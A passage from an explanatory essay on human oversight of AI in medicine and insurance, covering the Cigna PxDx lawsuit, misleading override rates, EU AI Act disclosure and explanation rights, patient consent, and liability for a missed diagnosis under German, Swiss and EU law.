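Both accounts could be partly true. If the policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can spot a mismatch from the diagnosis and test codes without opening the patient's file. But the doctor is then only checking that the software compared the codes correctly, and cannot discover that this patient needed the test for a reason the codes leave out.

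The court has not yet decided who is right in the lawsuit, a proposed class action in California. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna's unrebutted evidence showed that the system had not processed their cases.

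The judge allowed other claims about PxDx to continue. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that medical directors did decide, since doctors signed the denials. The judge held that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's decision just because the director "pushes the button". At this stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the ruling settles what the plans require but not what Cigna's doctors did.

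Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that month, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October for permission to represent other patients, with further briefs until March 2027. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### What an override rate can show

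The fourth question, how often reviewers depart from the machine, is usually the easiest to answer and the easiest to misread. The override rate depends on the system's error rate (e), the detection rate (h) and the false override rate (f). In symbols, it is

eh + (1 − e)f

Very different combinations can produce the same override rate. In the table, three invented departments each handle 10,000 cases and override the system in 100 of them, a rate of 1 per cent.

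| | Department A | Department B | Department C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Correct outputs the reviewers wrongly change | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 900 | 180 |

Department A has a good system and excellent reviewers. Department B has a bad system, and its reviewers miss nine errors in ten. Department C would do better without its reviewers. A rate near zero is ambiguous in the same way, because reviewers change few or no decisions both when the system is almost perfect and when they never check it.

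To tell the departments apart, the inspector has to check cases. A random sample of 300 from the 9,900 in which human and machine agreed would contain no errors in Department A, about 27 in Department B and about three in Department C. The inspector should also examine the 100 overrides, since 90 of those in Department C were wrong. Even if the sample of 300 contained no errors, up to about 1 per cent of the agreed cases could still be wrong.

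Whoever checks the sample needs the full file and should not know what the machine or the first reviewer decided. Otherwise they may repeat the mistake they are supposed to find. An assessor who saw only Cigna's two codes would probably have confirmed the denial of the vitamin D test.

A high override rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. The professionals in the European experiment disagreed with the AI almost half the time and still discriminated. Hiring decisions often have no single right answer to check them against, so the inspector should also compare how applicants with similar qualifications but different genders or nationalities fared, including those who never reached the shortlist.

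An inspector cannot use successful appeals in place of a random sample of decisions. People who appeal tend to have more time, money or expertise than those who give up. Van Terheyden, for example, could argue with Cigna's doctors as a fellow doctor. If only 5 per cent of patients appeal, most of the inspector's sample should come from the other 95 per cent.

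## Informing the person affected and deciding who is liable

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. The woman in the waiting room had no reason to ask a nurse to check her priority, because nobody had told her that software had set it. If she had known, she could have served as another check on the system, since she could feel herself getting worse.

### The duty to inform

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people if a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. A hospital will have to inform patients even if a doctor makes the final decision. The text published by the European Commission doesn't specify the wording or timing of the notice, so a line on the admission form might be enough. A notice at the triage terminal would help patients more, especially if it told them to call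 a nurse as soon as they felt worse.

The duty to inform does not cover software that reads scans if it is high-risk only as a medical device. Triage software is harder to classify because it may be both an Annex III system and a medical device. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), both sets of rules apply to such software under the draft guidelines. This is the better reading, because Annex III lists emergency triage without exempting medical devices. A manufacturer might still argue that the software falls outside Annex III and that patients need not be told about it, because the draft, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems*, classifies triage systems that meet the conditions for regulated products as high-risk under the product rules.

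Two other duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a hospital that collects data from a patient for a solely automated decision must tell her at that point that the decision will be automated, and explain the logic and the likely consequences. At the triage terminal, it must do this before she types in her symptoms. Italy goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

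### When consent to treatment covers AI

Section 630e of the German Civil Code requires doctors to explain a treatment's nature, risks, prospects and alternatives in person. It does not mention AI. A 2006 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice shows how the rule applies to new technology. A patient had suffered nerve damage after a robot called Robodoc milled her thigh bone for an artificial hip. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. She still lost, because the doctors had warned her about nerve damage.

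For Switzerland, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, distinguish AI that supports a doctor's decision from AI that makes the decision. Consent to treatment ordinarily covers the first kind, much as it covers other hospital software. The second kind needs specific consent, because patients do not expect a machine to replace the doctor's decision. The article is an ethical and legal viewpoint from January 2025 and does not bind any court. Its examples include the following:

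| Use of AI | Does consent to treatment cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that measures the depth of anaesthesia | Yes | It informs the anaesthetist's decision |
| Experimental system that sets the anaesthetic dose itself | No | The AI determines the dose |
| Software that checks for drug interactions | Yes | It informs the doctor's decision |
| Software that predicts a future heart-rhythm disorder from a normal ECG | No | The doctor cannot verify the prediction |
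| Chatbot that takes the medical history | No | The patient must know that it is not a doctor |

The ECG example shows a weakness in the distinction. Formally, the AI only supports the decision, because a doctor still prescribes the blood thinner, which the patient may have to take for life and which increases the risk of bleeding. Shaw and colleagues nevertheless require consent because the doctor has nothing to check the prediction against. A clearer test would be whether the doctor can check the AI's answer and does so in practice. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid asking for consent by having a doctor sign results that nobody examines.

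Shaw and colleagues also require specific consent if the AI is not yet an accepted standard or if the hospital uses it in an unusual way. They say patients should be told if the AI recommends a much riskier treatment than the doctors do, and should give explicit consent before their data leaves the hospital. The SAMW / FMH guide is less strict about sharing data, since it allows an outside company to process it on the doctor's behalf under a suitable contract. Shaw and colleagues add that doctors may one day have to warn patients when a hospital does not use AI that would make their care safer.

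A hospital that tells a patient too little about its use of AI will not always owe damages. In Germany, it must prove that it informed the patient and obtained her consent, but it can argue that she would have agreed anyway. She then has to explain why full information would have presented her with a real dilemma. Such a dilemma is quite plausible with an experimental dosing system, but much less so with a drug-interaction check.

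### What a patient can demand before treatment

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies to decisions that the deployer bases on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this right and the duty to inform begin on the same day.

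Article 86 applies only after the deployer has taken a decision, so it cannot stop that decision. It can still help before treatment if the decision concerns access to care. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives software that assesses eligibility for preventive screening, such as a mammogram, as an example of a high-risk system. A woman excluded from screening could ask why, correct a wrong entry and still have the examination in time. The right to an explanation is of little use in the emergency department, because Article 86 sets no deadline for providing one.

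*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 per cent probability of being malignant. Her patient asks why, but she has only the number and a map of the areas the software focused on. Ankolekar derives a right to an explanation from the AI Act, but overlooks that Article 86 does not cover software that is high-risk only as a medical device. The GDPR may not help either because, as Ankolekar notes, its rules on automated decisions usually do not apply once a doctor makes the final decision. Human oversight can therefore weaken a patient's claim to an explanation.

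The radiologist's patient still has the older right to information before treatment. His doctor must explain why she recommends a biopsy, what else the nodule could be and what would happen if they waited. Ankolekar suggests that patients need to know how confident the system is, where it is known to perform poorly and what alternatives they have. This information is more useful than a description of the algorithm, particularly since between 22 and 58 per cent of EU citizens report difficulty with health information. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise calls for explanations that enable people to challenge a decision.

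Patients have no general right to a doctor's own judgment on questions that software answers. The GDPR's right to human intervention covers only some automated decisions and may come too late. In May 2026 the Deutscher Ärztetag therefore demanded that patients be able to get a doctor's assessment and decision at any time, as well as a second opinion from a doctor who does not use AI. This political demand has not changed the law.

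German patients with statutory insurance already have a right to a second opinion before certain planned operations, including some on the knee, hip and spine. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell them about this right, generally at least ten days before the operation. The law does not require the second doctor to work without AI. A patient who wants an independent view would have to ask for the original images and make sure the second doctor does not see the software's markings or the first report.

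A second opinion without AI may also be less accurate, as the clinicians' unaided readings were in the Peking knee study, so a patient should not assume the unaided doctor is right when the two opinions differ. The disagreement is a reason to repeat the scan or examine the knee again before anyone operates.

| What the patient demands | Legal basis | Can she use it before treatment? |
|---|---|---|
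| An explanation of a decision based on AI | Article 86 of the AI Act, for Annex III systems from December 2027 | Sometimes, if the decision concerns access to care and the answer comes in time |
| An explanation of the proposed treatment | German and Swiss consent law | Yes, except in emergencies that allow no time for it |
| A doctor's own judgment | No general right | Yes, if a doctor is available |
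| A second opinion without AI | No specific right | Usually possible in planned care, rarely in an emergency |

### Refusing AI when there is no alternative

Any competent patient may refuse treatment, but that right does not oblige a hospital to offer the same treatment without AI. A patient who doesn't want software to assess her mole has no real choice if the only alternative is a dangerous four-month wait for a dermatologist. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that hospitals respect a refusal where a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care.

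That does not settle who must create the alternative. Keeping a separate pathway for the few patients who refuse AI takes doctors away from other patients. It would be unreasonable to require this for a program that checks drug interactions. For triage, however, the alternative is a nurse, whom the hospital needs anyway in case the software fails. For a discharge or a refusal of care, the hospital should likewise offer a human assessment within a medically safe time. Before the patient chooses, the hospital should tell her how long she would wait on each pathway.

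The alternative may also get worse over time, because doctors who rarely work without AI may lose practice. A patient who refuses AI could then get a less skilled examination. Yu adds that patients, relatives and clinicians may disagree about using AI. A teenager may be happy with it while her parents object. Hospitals should settle in advance who decides, because an argument in the emergency department takes time.

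### What patients say they want

The largest international survey supports a combination of doctor and AI. For Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries answered a questionnaire between February and November 2023. About 57 per cent had a positive view of AI in medicine and 10 per cent a negative one. The patients also said who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were equally accurate:

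| Preferred arrangement | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both together, doctors decide | 72.9% |
| Both together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both together, AI decides | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Almost four in five thus wanted a doctor to have the final word, but few wanted to exclude AI. The question assumed equal accuracy, so the answers do not show what patients would prefer if the AI were clearly better. In a question closer to that case, 70.2 per cent chose an accurate system with a comprehensible decision path over a more accurate one without it.

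Patients disagreed more about which errors they would rather risk. 46.5 per cent preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms, while 36.3 per cent preferred one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. A hospital therefore cannot assume that every patient wants the AI set to miss as little as possible.

The hospitals did not draw a random sample, and about half the patients came from radiology departments. Only 26 per cent described their knowledge of AI as good or expert, and AI has changed greatly since 2023. A more recent survey, *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, nevertheless had broadly similar results. In it, 71 per cent of patients thought that the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9 per cent disagreed. Being treated as a person was important to 93 per cent.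 These results show whom patients expect to answer their questions, but not who should pay when something goes wrong.

### Liability for one missed diagnosis

Suppose a 58-year-old man in Germany has a chest X-ray because of a cough. The software marks the image as normal, and a radiologist confirms this after 25 seconds. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds advanced lung cancer. Looking back, its doctors can see the tumour on the first image.

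#### The manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, provided a defect caused death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

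One missed tumour does not prove that the software is defective, because no scan reader finds every tumour. If the manufacturer correctly stated that its software misses one in a hundred, this patient may simply have been unlucky. He would have a better case if the software missed one in five tumours of his kind and the manufacturer had not disclosed this.

The patient cannot establish this from his own X-ray. If he presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under the directive, the patient must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

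The directive also lets the patient claim the full amount from the manufacturer when a defect and the radiologist's carelessness both contributed to the injury. The manufacturer may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

The EU's new product liability directive protects only some personality rights, because a breach of privacy or discrimination is not by itself grounds for a claim. If software sends a patient's diagnosis to an employer, the patient has to rely on the GDPR's right to compensation or on national law. The rules based on the EU's 1985 directive still apply to software already on the market, and lawyers dispute whether software counts as a product under those rules. Swiss product liability law also follows the 1985 model.

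#### The hospital

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

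*Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation* (De Micco, Grassi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier proposal that went further. A 2020 European Parliament resolution would have made operators of high-risk AI liable without fault, except in cases of force majeure. They would have had to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million for death or injury. Under such a rule, the man could probably have claimed compensation from the hospital without proving that anyone there had made a mistake. The proposal never became law, so national malpractice law decides his claim against the hospital.

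In Germany, the hospital owes treatment that meets the accepted professional standard and is liable for its staff's negligence. It is also liable for its own organisational failures, such as buying software unsuited to its patients, ignoring a warning or giving radiologists too little time. The man must normally prove that there was an error and that it caused his injury. Section 630h of the Civil Code eases this burden if a risk that the hospital could fully control has materialised, as with a badly maintained device. It is uncertain whether this rule covers a wrong output from correctly installed software, because the hospital can control the installation but not everything the software has learned.

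Under Swiss law, liability depends on who runs the hospital. For private treatment, the patient claims under the contract, and the provider is liable for its auxiliaries under Article 101 of the Code of Obligations. The SAMW / FMH guide suggests considering whether to apply this rule to AI by analogy. A hospital would then be liable for the software much as it is for an assistant. This would help patients, but the guide cannot bind the courts. Public hospitals generally fall under cantonal law, and in most cantons the patient claims against the public body and cannot sue the doctor.

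#### The doctor

The German patient can also sue the radiologist personally for negligence, which depends on whether a careful specialist would have seen the tumour. The doctors who found it later knew where to look, so their view may be unfair to the radiologist. A better test would be to mix the image with other X-rays and show them to radiologists who know nothing about the case.

German courts are fairly lenient when a doctor reaches a wrong but defensible diagnosis, but stricter when the doctor omits a necessary examination. If the software had marked a suspicious area and the radiologist had failed to order a CT scan, the court would therefore judge her more strictly. A gross error can also shift the burden of proof, so that the defendant must show that the error did not cause the injury.

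The outcome often depends on causation, because the man may have to prove that treatment fourteen months earlier would have led to a better result. German and Swiss courts do not ordinarily award damages for a lost chance of recovery alone, so he could prove that everyone involved made mistakes and still receive nothing. If several parties are liable, he can claim the full amount from any of them, but he cannot recover more than that in total. The parties, or more often their insurers, then divide the amount among themselves.

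### The overseer as a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system instead, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

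A well-known example is the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, in which the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as Htin recounts. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bears some blame, since she could have watched the road. The objection is that the public and the prosecutors focused on her lapse, although Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail.

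Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a warning and a child comes to harm, but also for enforcing discriminatory recommendations. A nurse who oversees a triage list can end up in the same position, especially if the hospital expects her to follow the software but records every decision under her name.

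German and Swiss malpractice law gives staff some financial protection, because the patient usually claims compensation from the hospital and an insurer pays. But prosecutors can charge a doctor or nurse personally with causing injury or death by negligence, and insurance cannot protect them from a sentence or damage to their reputation. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition of effective oversight, a person who lacked the power or knowledge to intervene is not morally responsible. An investigation should therefore first establish what the overseer could have done.

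### Whether doctors should answer for system faults

In one resolution, the Deutscher Ärztetag calls for a statute that clearly divides liability between manufacturers, operators and users, and ensures that doctors are not liable for malfunctions or errors inherent in AI systems. It also demands that a doctor approve important medical decisions. These demands are consistent only if the exemption from liability is limited to errors that the doctor could not reasonably have detected. Otherwise, a doctor who carelessly approved an AI's wrong diagnosis would not be liable.

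The main objection is that people check less carefully if they have nothing to lose. According to De Micco and colleagues, the European Economic and Social Committee made a related argument against giving robots legal personality, fearing that shifting liability from manufacturers to robots would remove the incentive to prevent harm. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* points out that liability lets patients act mainly after they have been harmed. If it also fails to encourage doctors to check, it does not protect later patients.

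However, liability encourages useful checks only if a check can reveal the error. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. Suppose that a radiologist's careful reading of a scan costs €10 and prevents a loss of €200,000 in one of 5,000 cases. The reading saves an average of €40 per case, so the radiologist should do it. If the tumour shows only in patterns that no human can see, Htin says that the burden of checking approaches infinity, but it is simpler to say that the reading has no benefit.

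Threatening a doctor with liability for errors she cannot see may even do harm. She may order needless scans to protect herself, or agree with the software because that seems easier to defend in court. The SAMW / FMH guide offers a better rule, which makes doctors liable for harmful misjudgements within their professional control.

In the case of the missed tumour, the radiologist would be liable for failing to notice what a careful specialist would have seen in the time available, and the hospital for allowing too little time. The manufacturer would be liable for a defect, whether or not the doctor could have caught it. This gives each of them a reason to prevent the errors they can influence, and it addresses the doctors' legitimate concern without excusing careless approval.

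### Records that show who could have intervened

A court can apply this rule only if it knows what each person was able to do. A log of the last click would show that the radiologist approved the X-ray, but not that the software had already marked it as normal or how many images she had to read. Such a log can itself turn the overseer into a moral crumple zone. A useful record would contain the following:

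| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, input, output and stated confidence | What the system did, and whether other patients were exposed to the same fault |
| When the output appeared, who received it and when it took effect | Whether anyone could have acted first |
| The rota and each person's access rights | Who was on duty and could override or stop the system |
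| Number of cases and time allowed for each | Whether the overseer had enough time |
| Training and warnings about known faults | Whether the overseer could have recognised the error |
| What the overseer opened, decided and gave as a reason | Whether a real review took place |
| What staff told the patient, and her answer | Whether she consented, refused or asked for a doctor |

In the X-ray case, the rota might show that the radiologist had two hours for 240 images, or 30 seconds each. Her 25 seconds would then seem to reflect the pace the hospital had set more than carelessness. If her screen had displayed a warning that the software often missed tumours in that area, such a quick review would be harder to justify.

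The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short here. The first hospital could have deleted its logs eight months before the second found the man's tumour, unless another law required it to keep them. German doctors must keep patient records for ten years after treatment, so the hospital should store the AI's output and the doctor's response in those records. If a necessary measure is missing from the record, German courts presume that the doctor did not take it.

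Ten years may still be too short a time to keep logs, because the new Product Liability Directive allows claims for slowly emerging injuries up to 25 years after the product came onto the market, and Swiss law allows claims for bodily injury for up to 20 years. Manufacturers should also preserve old software versions so that an expert can run the same image through them again. Because detailed logs contain sensitive patient data and show how fast each employee works, the hospital should restrict access to them and tell staff what it records and how long it keeps the data.

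Patients in Germany have a right to inspect their complete medical record. The woman with the heart attack could use this right to find out when the software ranked her and who could have changed the list. The space for the overseer's name would be empty for that Saturday, and the hospital would have to explain why.
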